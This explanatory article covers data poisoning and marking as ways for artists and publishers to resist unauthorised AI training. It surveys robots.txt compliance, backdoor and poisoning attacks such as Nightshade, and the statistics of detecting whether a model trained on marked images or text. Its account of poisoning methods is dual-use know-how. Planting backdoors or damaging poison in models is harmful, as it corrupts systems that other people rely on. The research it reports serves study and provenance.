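# Data poisoning as resistance to unauthorised AI training: methods and ethics

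## What it means to corrupt training data, and why people do it

Companies and researchers build AI models largely from material that other people put on the internet, such as pictures, articles, forum posts and program code. Some of those people object, and over the past several years computer scientists have given them ways to alter their files before anyone collects them. The alterations are usually too faint for people to notice. Depending on the method, they leave a trace in any model trained on the files, make the files useless for training, or make the model worse. Tampering of this kind is generally called data poisoning, and researchers long studied it mainly as a threat.

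The *data holder* is the person or organisation whose pictures, text or code may end up in a training set, whether or not they own the copyright. The *trainer* is whoever collects the data and trains a model on it.

### From a web page to a trained model

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies what it finds. For image generators, the result is often a list of web addresses. LAION-5B, a public dataset, lists the addresses of five billion pictures, each with a caption. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains that such a list doesn't contain the pictures themselves. A trainer downloads them from the addresses, sometimes long after the list came out. The trainer then pairs each picture with the caption that the compilers took from the page, and nobody looks through all five billion by hand.

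The trainer then takes a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. The network produces an output for each item, and a program measures how far that output is from the correct one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After billions of repetitions, the weights fit whatever regularities the data contains. Many trainers avoid most of this work by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Someone who wants an image generator to imitate a particular artist would normally fine-tune it on that artist's pictures.

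Part of the network, the *feature extractor*, turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and the output depends on these. The rest of the network treats two pictures with similar features as similar, even if they look different to a person. A *perturbation* is a small change to the data, usually meant to affect a model without being visible to people. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective tools for images, traces the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered that almost any picture *x* has a faint perturbation δ such that *x* + δ looks the same to us but changes the network's output, so that f(*x* + δ) ≠ f(*x*). Their result concerned models that had already been trained. Poisoning is harder, because the altered picture has to change the weights during training so that the model later makes mistakes on *other* pictures.

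The data holder needs a network to compute a perturbation, but does not have the trainer's. The holder therefore uses a substitute, called a *surrogate model*, and hopes that the perturbation will also affect the trainer's network. It often does, because separately trained networks tend to rely on the same faint patterns.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic demonstration, in which the makers of a traffic-sign classifier added a yellow sticker to some of the training pictures and mislabelled them. The classifier read ordinary stop signs correctly but mistook stop signs with a yellow sticker for speed limit signs.

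Suppose a data holder picks one of 1,000 possible marks at random, adds it to every picture before publishing, and later measures how strongly a suspect model responds to each of the 1,000. If the model never saw the pictures, the published mark has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the strongest response. If it does get the strongest response, the test's *p-value* is 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model had not been trained on the marked data. People often misread it as the probability that the trainer is innocent, which also depends on how plausible the accusation was to begin with.

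### Attacker and victim change places

In computer security, data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data so that the model later fails in a way that suits the attacker. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a dishonest company that floods a customer's inbox with spam containing a rival's name, until the spam filter associates the name with spam and discards the rival's real messages. They sort such attacks by result. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy, a targeted attack causes an error on a single chosen item, and a backdoor attack causes errors on any input containing a trigger chosen by the attacker.

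The villain in all of this is the person who tampers, and the victim is the honest party who trains. Put a painter in place of the dishonest company, and in place of the spam filter an image generator whose makers took her paintings, and the mathematics carries over while the moral labels stop fitting. Zhang and colleagues simply swap them: the owner of the picture is the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted system the "adversary". They write the protector's problem as two conditions on the altered picture *x̃*:

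- d(*x*, *x̃*) ≤ ε: the altered picture stays within a small distance ε of the original, so that people can still enjoy it.
- F(g(*x̃*)) ≠ *y*: the unwanted system F fails to produce *y*, the output its operator is after, even once that operator has processed the picture in some way g.

The swap also reverses what counts as a convincing test. Security researchers can assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, because that is the worst case for the defence. For a data holder the same assumption is far too optimistic, since they probably won't know the details of the model that trains on their work. Protective tools therefore face a more demanding test when they are tried against a model the holder has never seen.

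### Unauthorised in which sense?

Training can be unauthorised because it breaks the law, because it breaks a licence or a site's terms of service, or because the data holder has said no. Arguments about the subject shift between these meanings, even though training can be unauthorised in one sense and not in another.

Take a photographer in Germany who shows her pictures on her own site, with no terms of use, and posts an AI company a letter forbidding it to train on them. The company trains on them anyway. It has acted against her stated wish. It has broken no contract, because there was none. And it may well have stayed within the law: the European Union permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible material unless the rightholder reserves that use, and German law, as Lawenda (2026) notes in *Who sets the consent signal?*, recognises a reservation for online works only in machine-readable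 form. A paper letter is not that. (Whether the mining rule covers the training of language models at all was a question still pending before the EU's Court of Justice in October 2026.)

Artists who complain of unauthorised training generally mean it in the third sense, which is also the easiest of the three to establish because it doesn't require a court ruling.

### Why asking has not been enough

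Site owners usually ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a text file that lists crawlers and the pages they should not visit. The convention dates from 1994. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, points out that nothing on the server enforces the file, so a crawler that ignores it gets the page like any other visitor.

Many data holders cannot ask AI crawlers to stay away. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. They also examined 1,182 artists' websites. Eight providers hosted more than three quarters of these, and only one of the eight let customers edit the file, in its paid version. Squarespace instead offered a simple switch against AI crawlers, which 17% of the artists it hosted had turned on. Lawenda checked about 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026 and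 found opt-out rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Most of the Czech opt-outs come from a single shop platform that adds them to its customers' sites by default. Without that platform, the Czech rate would be 0.84%.

When a website's robots.txt file asks AI crawlers to stay away, large AI trainers mostly comply, at least with the crawlers that carry their names. Liu and colleagues set up two websites that barred AI crawlers and monitored them for six months, to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting. Seven complied, including the ones OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to collect training data, but ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and crawled anyway. Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University studied web scrapers more broadly and found a similar result, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025).

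TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring, reports much worse figures. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 13.26% for the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3%. Digiday reported that the share had reached 30% by the last quarter. TollBit has a commercial interest in raising alarm and, more importantly, it counts all AI bots, including those that fetch a page when someone asks a chatbot about it. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to such visits, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). The rise is therefore poor evidence of how often bots collecting training data ignore robots.txt.

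Even when crawlers obey robots.txt perfectly, it leaves gaps. The file covers only one site, so if a fan reposts a painting elsewhere, the other site's file applies. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law, calls the protocol "a leaky solution" for this reason. Site owners also can't name a crawler they have never heard of, so they can only use the file to exclude it by banning all crawlers.

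Websites can enforce a block on training crawlers, and the tools for doing so are improving. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare, whose network handles more than a fifth of web domains, has by default blocked training crawlers from new customers' pages that carry advertisements. But its training block also stops Googlebot, which collects pages for both search and training, so an illustrator who needs clients to find her through Google may not want to use it.

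It is also hard for data holders to check whether a model was trained on their work. California and the EU both require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but a data holder wants to know whether a specific item, such as their own picture, was included. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call the ability to find this out "membership access", a level of disclosure beyond the summaries. Questioning the model does not settle the matter either, because a model can retain an item without ever reproducing it.

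Altering the files looks attractive because it needs nobody else's cooperation. Of the 203 artists in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 83% had taken some step against AI, and 71% of those used Glaze, a program that disguises an artist's style. The share among artists at large is probably lower, because the researchers recruited through artists' own networks and one researcher, Ben Zhao, helped to create Glaze.

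### Proving the use, denying the benefit, damaging the model

Data holders who alter their files may want to *prove* that a trainer used them, to *deny* the trainer any benefit from them, or to *damage* the resulting model. To distinguish these aims by comparing models, let D be everyone else's data, H the holder's clean files, H′ the altered versions, and A(…) how well a model performs after training on the data in brackets.

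| Aim | Intended result | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the use | A(D + H′) ≈ A(D + H) | as good as with the clean files |
| Deny the benefit | A(D + H′) ≈ A(D) | as if the trainer had never taken the files |
| Damage the model | A(D + H′) < A(D) | worse than if the trainer had left them alone |

Now imagine an illustrator with 200 paintings of haunted forests on her site, and a trainer whose crawler has collected the lot.

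An artist who wants proof that a model was trained on her paintings can use *marking*. She alters the paintings so that a model trained on them carries a detectable trace but works as well as it otherwise would. The trainer's test results don't change, and users who ask for a haunted forest still get one. Months later she queries the model, computes a p-value to test for the trace, and has her lawyer write to the trainer, who has noticed nothing until then.

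Denial takes two forms. *Cloaking* alters images so that a model learns a false version of a face or an artistic style. Someone who fine-tunes an image generator on an artist's 200 cloaked paintings and asks for a forest in her style may get something closer to cubism, and will see at once that the imitation has failed. If a company mixed those paintings into five billion other pictures, only the few users who typed in her name would notice anything unusual. An *unlearnable example* is a training item altered so that a model trained on it performs badly on clean data. A program trained to sort paintings by subject using only such altered files could score well on those files but fail on ordinary paintings. The trainer would discover this in testing, or users would discover it later.

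An artist who wants to cause damage publishes *damaging poison*, altered or false data meant to make a model worse for everyone who uses it. She might alter her pictures of forests so that a feature extractor represents them as cakes, while leaving them captioned "forest". With enough such pictures in the training set, a user who asks for a forest gets something cake-like. The trainer learns of the problem through complaints, or through tests if they include forests, and then has to find the cause among billions of files. According to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, a few hundred pictures treated with Nightshade, the best-known tool of this type, can be enough to make a model confuse two things.

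One person can have more than one aim. Mignon Zakuga paints book covers and game art, and her would-be clients had begun using AI pictures that resembled hers. She told the magazine that she runs every new piece through Nightshade and then through Glaze. Processing a single image can take hours, and it cannot protect the pictures that crawlers collected before she started.

### What the data holder does not know

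The illustrator has to choose her alteration without knowing what will happen to the file or how the model's network is built (its architecture). Some methods depend heavily on the architecture. Cinà and colleagues discuss one that makes a feature extractor produce matching numbers for two pictures. It works if the trainer leaves the extractor unchanged, but fails if training updates the extractor, because the numbers no longer match.

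She does not know what else is in the training set, either. Her 200 paintings could be the whole of a hobbyist's fine-tuning set, or 0.000004% of five billion pictures. Carlini and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded with as little as 0.001% of the data, which at that scale would mean 50,000 pictures. (An attack on one subject, such as forests, may need far fewer, because the poison competes mainly with other pictures of forests.)

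Someone who poisons her own pictures has only partial control over their labels. She can write the caption on her own page, but once the compilers of a dataset have copied it, their copy stays the same even if she later changes the picture. Anyone training a model can also discard that caption and generate a new one. If they do, a poison that relies on the mismatch between a cake-like picture and the word "forest" loses the caption it needs.

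Of the unknowns, filtering favours the trainer most. Any trainer may routinely shrink and compress pictures, which can accidentally remove a perturbation, and one who suspects tampering can process the files deliberately to remove it. The illustrator had already made her choice when she uploaded the pictures. Zhang and colleagues find that researchers have tested most protections mainly against trainers who adapt little or not at all, and that claims of protection most often fail against a trainer who knows about the method and works to defeat it.

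## Marking images so that training on them can be detected

Photo agencies have long hidden faint codes, or watermarks, in their pictures so that they can recognise copies. An ordinary watermark can't reveal whether somebody trained a model on a picture, because a code that doesn't help the network produce the right output leaves hardly any trace in its weights. If an agency puts the same code on pictures of cats and dogs, for example, the code doesn't help the network tell them apart.

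*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by giving each kind of image its own mark, so that the mark helps a model tell the kinds apart. The name comes from the radioactive tracers used in medicine.

### A secret direction for each class

Their method applies to classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed classes such as "cat" and "lighthouse". The feature extractor φ turns a picture *x* into *d* numbers, its features φ(*x*), and the classifier has a list of *d* weights, *w*, for each class. To score a class, the classifier multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds the results. It then picks the class with the highest score. Both lists can be thought of as arrows in *d*-dimensional space, and a picture scores highly for a class when its features point roughly the same way as that class's weights.

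For each class, the data holder picks a secret vector *u* of length 1 in a random direction. She then alters her pictures of that class to shift their features slightly, from φ(*x*) to about φ(*x*) + α*u*, where α is the strength of the mark. The labels stay correct. Training adds multiples of the features of a class's pictures to that class's weights *w*, so every marked picture also adds a little of *u*. Because these contributions all point the same way, they tilt *w* towards *u*.

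The holder can edit only pixels, not features. Using a surrogate model's feature extractor, she looks for the altered picture *x̃* that minimises

L(*x̃*) = −(φ(*x̃*) − φ(*x*))·*u* + λ₁‖*x̃* − *x*‖ + λ₂‖φ(*x̃*) − φ(*x*)‖

The first term falls as the features move towards *u*. The second penalises changes to the pixels, and the third penalises any movement of the features, which discourages movement in directions other than *u*. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the penalties. A program repeatedly nudges each pixel in the direction that reduces L. It pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value, and every ten steps it rounds the pixels to whole numbers. Because trainers usually crop pictures at random, the program also averages L over many random crops.

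### From a tilt to a p-value

Suppose the holder has white-box access to the suspect model, meaning that she can inspect its weights. She measures the cosine similarity between *u* and *w*, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. If the trainer never used the marked pictures, *w* has nothing to do with *u*, because she drew *u* at random. The cosine then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/*d*. For an observed cosine τ above zero, the p-value is

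p = ½ [1 − I(τ²; ½, (*d*−1)/2)]

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, available in any statistics package. (The formula printed in the paper gives I itself, which is the probability of a cosine *closer* to zero than τ. This looks like a slip.)

When *d* = 512, the standard deviation is 1/√512, or about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.1 lies about 2.3 standard deviations above zero and has a p-value of about 0.012. That is weak evidence, because about 12 in 1,000 unmarked classes would have a cosine at least that high by chance.

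If the holder marked ten classes and all ten show a cosine of 0.1, multiplying the ten p-values gives about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. This overstates the evidence, because the product of ten numbers below 1 is small even when the model was not trained on marked images. Fisher's method corrects for this by computing Z = −2 Σ ln pᵢ, which for *k* unmarked classes follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. Here Z is −20 × ln 0.0118, or about 88.8, and the probability of a value at least that high with 20 degrees of freedom is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly 1 in 8 billion.

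Membership inference, which requires no marking, checks whether the model makes unusually small errors on the holder's pictures. But a model trained on similar pictures by other people might do so too, and nobody knows exactly how often. If the holder marks her pictures with a randomly chosen direction *u*, she can calculate the chance that a model not trained on them would match it. She should be able to prove when she chose *u*, for instance by depositing a dated copy. Otherwise the trainer can reply that she tried directions until one fitted.

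A trainer who starts from random weights ends up with a different feature extractor, φₜ, whose 512 numbers need not correspond to those of the holder's extractor, φ₀. The holder runs both on a set of unmarked pictures and finds the matrix M that best satisfies φ₀(*x*) ≈ Mφₜ(*x*). She can then use M to express the suspect model's class weights in φ₀'s coordinates and compare them with *u*. The odds stay the same because she chose M without using *u*.

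### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is a standard collection of about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Sablayrolles and colleagues marked part of it and trained classifiers from scratch on the whole collection. With 1% of the pictures marked, they report a p-value below 0.0001 and a change in accuracy of about 0.1 percentage points, no more than the variation between two runs on the same data. The marked pictures had a signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 2 brightness levels out of 255.

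The result at 1% depends a good deal on the set-up. It came from training in which the program cropped each picture differently every time. With a fixed crop, the p-value for ResNet-18, the small network also used to compute the marks, was 0.22, which is no evidence. The marks carried over to other architectures unevenly, with p-values of about 10⁻⁷ for the larger ResNet-50 and 0.007 for VGG-16, an older design. When the team used an extractor trained on ImageNet to mark a different collection, made up of photographs of places, they had to mark 10% of it to get a p-value below 0.001.

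They acknowledge a more serious limit. Every trainer in their experiments treated the marked pictures as ordinary data. They write that someone looking for the mark would probably find its direction by analysing the features, but they did not test the method against such a trainer. They also did not test it against purification, which means processing pictures to strip out a perturbation before training.

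Most companies that sell access to a model let outsiders see its outputs but not its weights (black-box access). The holder can still compare the model's error on marked and unmarked pictures, and a lower error on the marked ones suggests that the model trained on them. This worked only when marked pictures made up about 20% of the training set. Distillation worked better. The holder trains a copy of the suspect model on its outputs, then inspects the copy's weights. This gave p-values below 0.001 when 2% of the suspect model's training pictures were marked, but it requires many queries and a model that reports its probability for every class.

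One per cent of ImageNet is about 12,800 pictures, and the holder has to know their classes in advance. This is feasible for an institute that publishes a whole dataset, but not for an illustrator who has 200 paintings and doesn't know what labels a trainer will give them.

### Holders who control only their own pictures

*Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (Wenger, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a crude mark. Its main example is someone who posts selfies and suspects a facial recognition company of training on them. She visibly blends an unrelated image into some of the selfies, at 40% strength in most of the experiments. A classifier trained on them learns to connect the blended image with whatever label the trainer gave her, much as a classifier that has only seen wolves in snow learns to treat snow as a sign of wolves. She doesn't need to know the label in advance, because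 she can find it by sending the model a few photographs of herself.

To test the model, she takes 250 pictures of other people and makes two versions of each, one with her mark and one with a similar mark she never used. She then uses a statistical test to check whether the model gives her label a higher average probability for the versions with her mark. She runs the test five times on fresh samples and counts the result as positive if the p-value falls below 0.1 in three of the runs.

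An isotope only has to stand out within one class, so it takes far fewer marked pictures than radioactive data. This suits faces particularly well, because one person's photographs form a class and that person may control much of it. Marking 10% of a class was usually enough. With up to 100 marked classes in ImageNet, the test detected 96% of the marks. It detected 89% when the researchers trained classifiers with 20 marked classes through Google's Vertex AI service, which hid the training process from them. They also tried radioactive data with black-box access on the smaller CIFAR-100 collection, and detected nothing even with 20% of the pictures marked.

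People can't edit surveillance footage, so Wenger and colleagues tested physical objects as marks. Sunglasses worked in 90% of tests, but only with a much looser threshold, and a bandana never worked. They also found that a trainer can reduce detection of the digital marks to zero by blending marks into every picture, but this lowers accuracy by at least 5%.

The reported false alarm rates are low, at 2% on ImageNet and 7% on Vertex with 20 marked classes, but they come from an easy case. The researchers took models that had trained on one of the two marks and counted how often the mark they had not trained on had the larger effect. A wrongly accused trainer's model would have trained on neither mark, and two arbitrary images may not affect such a model equally, because one may happen to look a little more like the class. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) raise this objection against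 a family of similar tests in *Data Taggants*.

### Secret keys

A holder who uses data taggants generates images of random noise and gives each one a random label. She keeps these pairs, called keys, secret. She then alters some of the images she publishes so that a model trained on them will associate each noise image with its label without ever having seen it. For each key, she takes real images that already have the key's label and adjusts their pixels until training on them would change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the key would. The published labels all remain correct.

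Later she sends the noise to a suspect model and checks whether each random label is among its ten most likely answers. Many services show a ranking even when they hide the probabilities. With 1,000 classes, a model that never trained on her data has a 1% chance of success per key, whatever else it trained on. If she has ten keys, one success gives a p-value of about 0.1, three give about 0.0001, and nine give about 10⁻¹⁷.

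Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,280 pictures. When the holder and the trainer used the same architecture and training recipe, the models ranked the right label in their top ten for 87.5% of the keys, and their accuracy on ordinary pictures did not drop noticeably. The method is much weaker when the holder guesses the architecture wrongly. When one side used a ResNet and the other a vision transformer, roughly one key in ten succeeded. Bouaziz and colleagues pooled four models to get p-values of around 0.01 in such cases, but a holder usually has only one suspect model, and a single success on one model is very weak evidence.

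They also did not test the case where a trainer mixes the marked dataset with others, which is what happens to pictures collected from the web. The alterations, about 10 brightness levels out of 255, are larger than those of radioactive data and leave a pattern resembling film grain in some pictures.

Zhu, Han and Yang (2025), in *HoneyImage*, keep the changes much smaller, at no more than 4 levels, by choosing carefully which pictures to alter. They borrow the idea from computer security, where an administrator may plant a fake customer record in a database and wait for someone to use it. They split the dataset in two, train a model on each half and have it classify the other half. The pictures with the largest errors are the hard ones, such as a blurry skin lesion that could belong to either of two classes. A model can usually classify these well only if it trained on them. They then adjust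 the hard pictures to widen the gap in error between a model that trained on them and one that didn't.

The holder later compares the suspect model's error on these pictures with that of her own model, which never saw them. If the difference exceeds a threshold, she concludes that the suspect was trained on them. Zhu and colleagues report reliable detection on four collections of 10,000 to 60,000 pictures, two of them medical, using 1% of each collection for the test. The holder has to choose the threshold herself, and the result isn't a p-value, because no random draw determines the odds of getting it by chance. The experiments also included only small suspect models. A large commercial model might classify the hard pictures correctly because it is better than the holder's own, and she would then accuse a trainer who hadn't used her pictures.

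### Tracing an output to its source

All four schemes are for classifiers, but an illustrator's dispute is more likely to be with the maker of an image generator. If she finds a generated forest that looks like one of hers, she will want to know whether it came from her paintings. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found that when the training set is large enough, a generated image often does not come from any particular person's work.

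Dai and Gifford attribute an output to an artist if leaving out that artist's work, with everything else unchanged, would have produced a different picture. Checking this directly means training a new model for every artist. They instead built a generator out of several diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. They trained each model on a different selection of artists and averaged the models' predictions. To see what the generator would have made without a given artist, they switched off the models trained on that artist and ran the rest from the same noise. Because each artist was assigned to a different combination of models, and the combinations were all the same size, at least one of the remaining models had trained on each of the other artists.

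They trained 24 such generators on between 256 and 162,770 pictures and measured how each output changed when they left out a single picture, a person or an artist. The largest change any one omission could cause shrank steadily as the training sets grew, which they call attribution decay. In a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to one output was a 15th-century painting, *Man in Prayer*, and leaving out the works of Robert Campin, one of its two possible painters, changed the output considerably. In another trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to one output was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but leaving out all his works made almost no difference. The effect also appeared in a small experiment with 1,282 conventionally trained models, so it isn't a by-product of the unusual design.

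Dai and Gifford note that even generators trained on about a billion pictures reproduce one almost exactly about once in a million outputs. Their result also concerns leaving out only one artist at a time, so leaving out a whole school of painters might still affect the output. *Guda* (2026) presents a method for estimating the influence of such groups.

In the study, Dai and Gifford put Jones's paintings in the training set themselves, but failed to find an output that depended on him. Wright (2026), in *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, covered the study for Gizmodo under a headline that called such proof impossible, which the study doesn't show. Marking concerns only whether a trainer used a picture, which is a separate question from whether a given output came from it.

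Dai and Gifford's explanation of the decay gives some reason to think that marks can escape it. They suspect that large training sets are highly redundant, so that a generator can learn from other painters whatever it would have learned from Jones. A secret random direction isn't redundant in this way, because nobody else's pictures contain it. But Dai and Gifford did not test any marks, and marks are also harder to detect when they cover only a small share of the dataset. The published tests needed 0.1% or 1% of a dataset, or a tenth of one class, to be marked, while the illustrator's 200 paintings are only 0.000004% of five billion pictures.

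A claimant in a copyright case generally has to show that the defendant had access to her work, and Dai and Gifford warn that companies might use unattributable outputs to argue that they had none. A positive marking test would directly rebut that argument, but it would not establish that any particular output copied her work. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, says in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that courts will need ways of assessing copying that don't rely on attribution. In Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026), Dai describes an irony for anyone who regards training as infringement: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

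A mark can also help to trace a generator's outputs if the company that trains the generator cooperates. *ProMark* (Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, 2024) puts a different watermark into the training pictures for each artist or style and trains the generator to reproduce it, so that a generated picture carries the watermark of the artist or style it draws on. The aim is to let artists receive credit or payment.

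## Marking text so that training on it can be detected

A newspaper that suspects a company of training a language model on its articles can begin by asking the model to continue one of them. If the model reproduces three paragraphs word for word, the newspaper has strong evidence. Claimants in the copyright suits against AI companies typically rely on passages extracted in this way, according to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024). But a model can learn from an article without being able to reproduce it, and then the newspaper needs a more sensitive test.

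The method usually proposed for detecting whether a model was trained on a text is membership inference, which looks for unusually small errors on that text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on a text, called the *loss*, is high when it assigns low probabilities to the tokens the text contains.

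### Why a low loss is weak evidence

The newspaper can't call the loss unusually low unless it knows what the loss would have been if the company had left the article out. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that no outsider can find this out. It would mean retraining the model many times without the article and counting how often the loss came out just as low. That count would give the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it flags a model that wasn't trained on the article. Retraining a large commercial model even once costs far too much, and companies rarely disclose the data and methods needed to do it.

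Researchers have tried cheaper comparisons. One is to compare the model's loss on older articles with its loss on articles published after the company finished collecting data, which the model can't have trained on. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model's loss would probably be higher on them even if it had trained on neither group. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but it limits the test to a few weeks of articles. The model may not have trained on any of those, because the company may have last copied the newspaper's site a year earlier.

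Comparing a published text with drafts that the author kept private can't reliably show whether a model trained on the text, because the model may have trained on other writing about it. Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could just as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because its training data would include Wikipedia articles and reviews that mention him. Similarly, some authors who sued OpenAI offered as evidence a chatbot's ability to summarise their books, but a model that trained only on other people's descriptions of the books might also be able to summarise them.

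Before the current lawsuits, Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already found, in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, that membership inference tests often flag items that merely resemble something in the training set. They imagined an investigator presenting such a test in court, and a company replying by showing how often it flags lookalikes.

### Random strings and copyright traps

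The newspaper can avoid the comparison problem in the same way as someone who marks pictures, by adding something random before it publishes. Say it puts a random nine-digit number in the article's page code, where a crawler will find it but readers won't. Later it measures the model's loss on many possible numbers, including the published one, and ranks them. For a set of |X| equally likely numbers, the chance that an innocent model ranks the right one among its top *k* is

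false-positive rate ≤ *k* / |X|

This holds however the company trained its model, as long as the newspaper draws the number truly at random and the number doesn't affect anything else in the training set. A meaningless string that nobody quotes meets the second condition, but "Harry Potter" falls far short of it.

A model is unlikely to memorise a string that appears only once among billions of pages. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes inserting a unique made-up sequence many times into a publisher's articles, where crawlers can read it but people can't see it. A later paper, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), mentions up to 1,000 repetitions.

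Repetition makes a trap vulnerable to deduplication, in which trainers routinely delete repeated material. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues point out that most trainers look only for repeated documents, so they miss a sequence that recurs in different articles. Removing repeated sequences would eliminate the trap, but this takes a lot of computing and can make the model worse at some tasks.

Even that search can miss copies. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained with and without deduplication. Among sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, deduplication reduced the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. It didn't help with sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, perhaps because it missed near-copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* exploits this gap by changing four tokens in each copy of a 100-token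 trap. This lowered the mean score for telling traps in the training set from traps outside it only from 0.90 to 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A trainer who deleted all near-copies would also lose a lot of harmless text, since almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile, a widely used training collection, had at least one near-copy.

A score of 0.87 measures how well the method works on average, not the odds that a particular accusation is wrong. Zhang, Das and colleagues criticise the original traps for not providing those odds. Ranking the trap against randomly drawn alternatives would provide them, but the publisher would need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

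### Watermarks in the wording

Word choice can also carry a mark. Developers of language models invented such watermarks to recognise their own models' output. In a common scheme, a program combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. It then makes the green ones slightly more probable before the model picks the next token. The division changes whenever the preceding tokens change, so no word is green everywhere and readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked text of 100 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, and 65 or more would occur by chance in only about 2 of 1,000 texts.

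Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up the watermark's bias. They took the word "radioactive" from the work on marked images. They had a watermarked Llama 2 model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the pairs were watermarked. The fine-tuned models did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on unmarked pairs.

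The test for the bias uses a simple count:

S = Σ W(*xₜ*; *s*, *wₜ*)

Here *xₜ* is a token that the suspect model produces, *wₜ* the few tokens before it, and *s* the secret key. W is 1 if the key makes *xₜ* green after *wₜ*, and 0 otherwise. If the model never trained on text marked with *s*, each of the N scored tokens has the same chance γ of being green, so S follows a binomial distribution with an average of γN. Sander and colleagues made a quarter of the vocabulary green and, when they had full access to the model, scored 225,000 tokens. A model that never trained on the marked text should then produce about 56,250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 205. Scoring this many tokens makes even a very faint bias detectable. If 25.5% of them were green instead of 25%, the count would be 5.5 standard deviations above the average, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

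The tester feeds marked text to the model and scores its prediction for each next token. Counting green tokens in the model's ordinary output works poorly, because the model has learned the bias only for token sequences that occurred in the marked text. If she can only see the model's answers, she sends it prompts like those in the marked data and scores the tokens that follow sequences from that data.

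How well detection works depends on whether the tester has the texts that might have been used for training. When Sander and colleagues had those watermarked texts, the texts needed to make up only 1% of the fine-tuning data to give a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ with full access to the model, and below 10⁻¹⁰ from the model's answers alone. Someone who marks her own work before publishing it is in roughly this position, provided that the trainer took most of what she published. When the researchers had only other texts with the same watermark, watermarked text had to make up 5% of the data for a p-value below 10⁻⁵ with full access, and about 10% from the answers alone. That answers-only test required about 1.5 million tokens of output, or about 15,000 short answers.

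Some watermarks are much harder to detect in a model trained on the marked text. When the division into green and red depended on the last four tokens instead of the last one, the typical p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to 0.04, because any given run of four tokens seldom recurs. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) tested a scheme that takes its randomness from a fixed list of numbers rather than from the preceding tokens. Their small models showed no trace of it after fine-tuning, with p-values of about 0.5.

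### TRACE

Most writers want to mark text that already exists. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) describes a system for this called TRACE. The holder of a dataset uses a watermarking language model to rephrase every item, publishes the rewritten version and keeps the watermark key. To test a suspect model, she needs only its answers.

TRACE uses SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind that chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities. In each of *d* rounds, every candidate gets a 0 or a 1 based on the key and the preceding tokens. Candidates with a 1 tend to advance, and the final winner goes into the text. Averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps its original probability.

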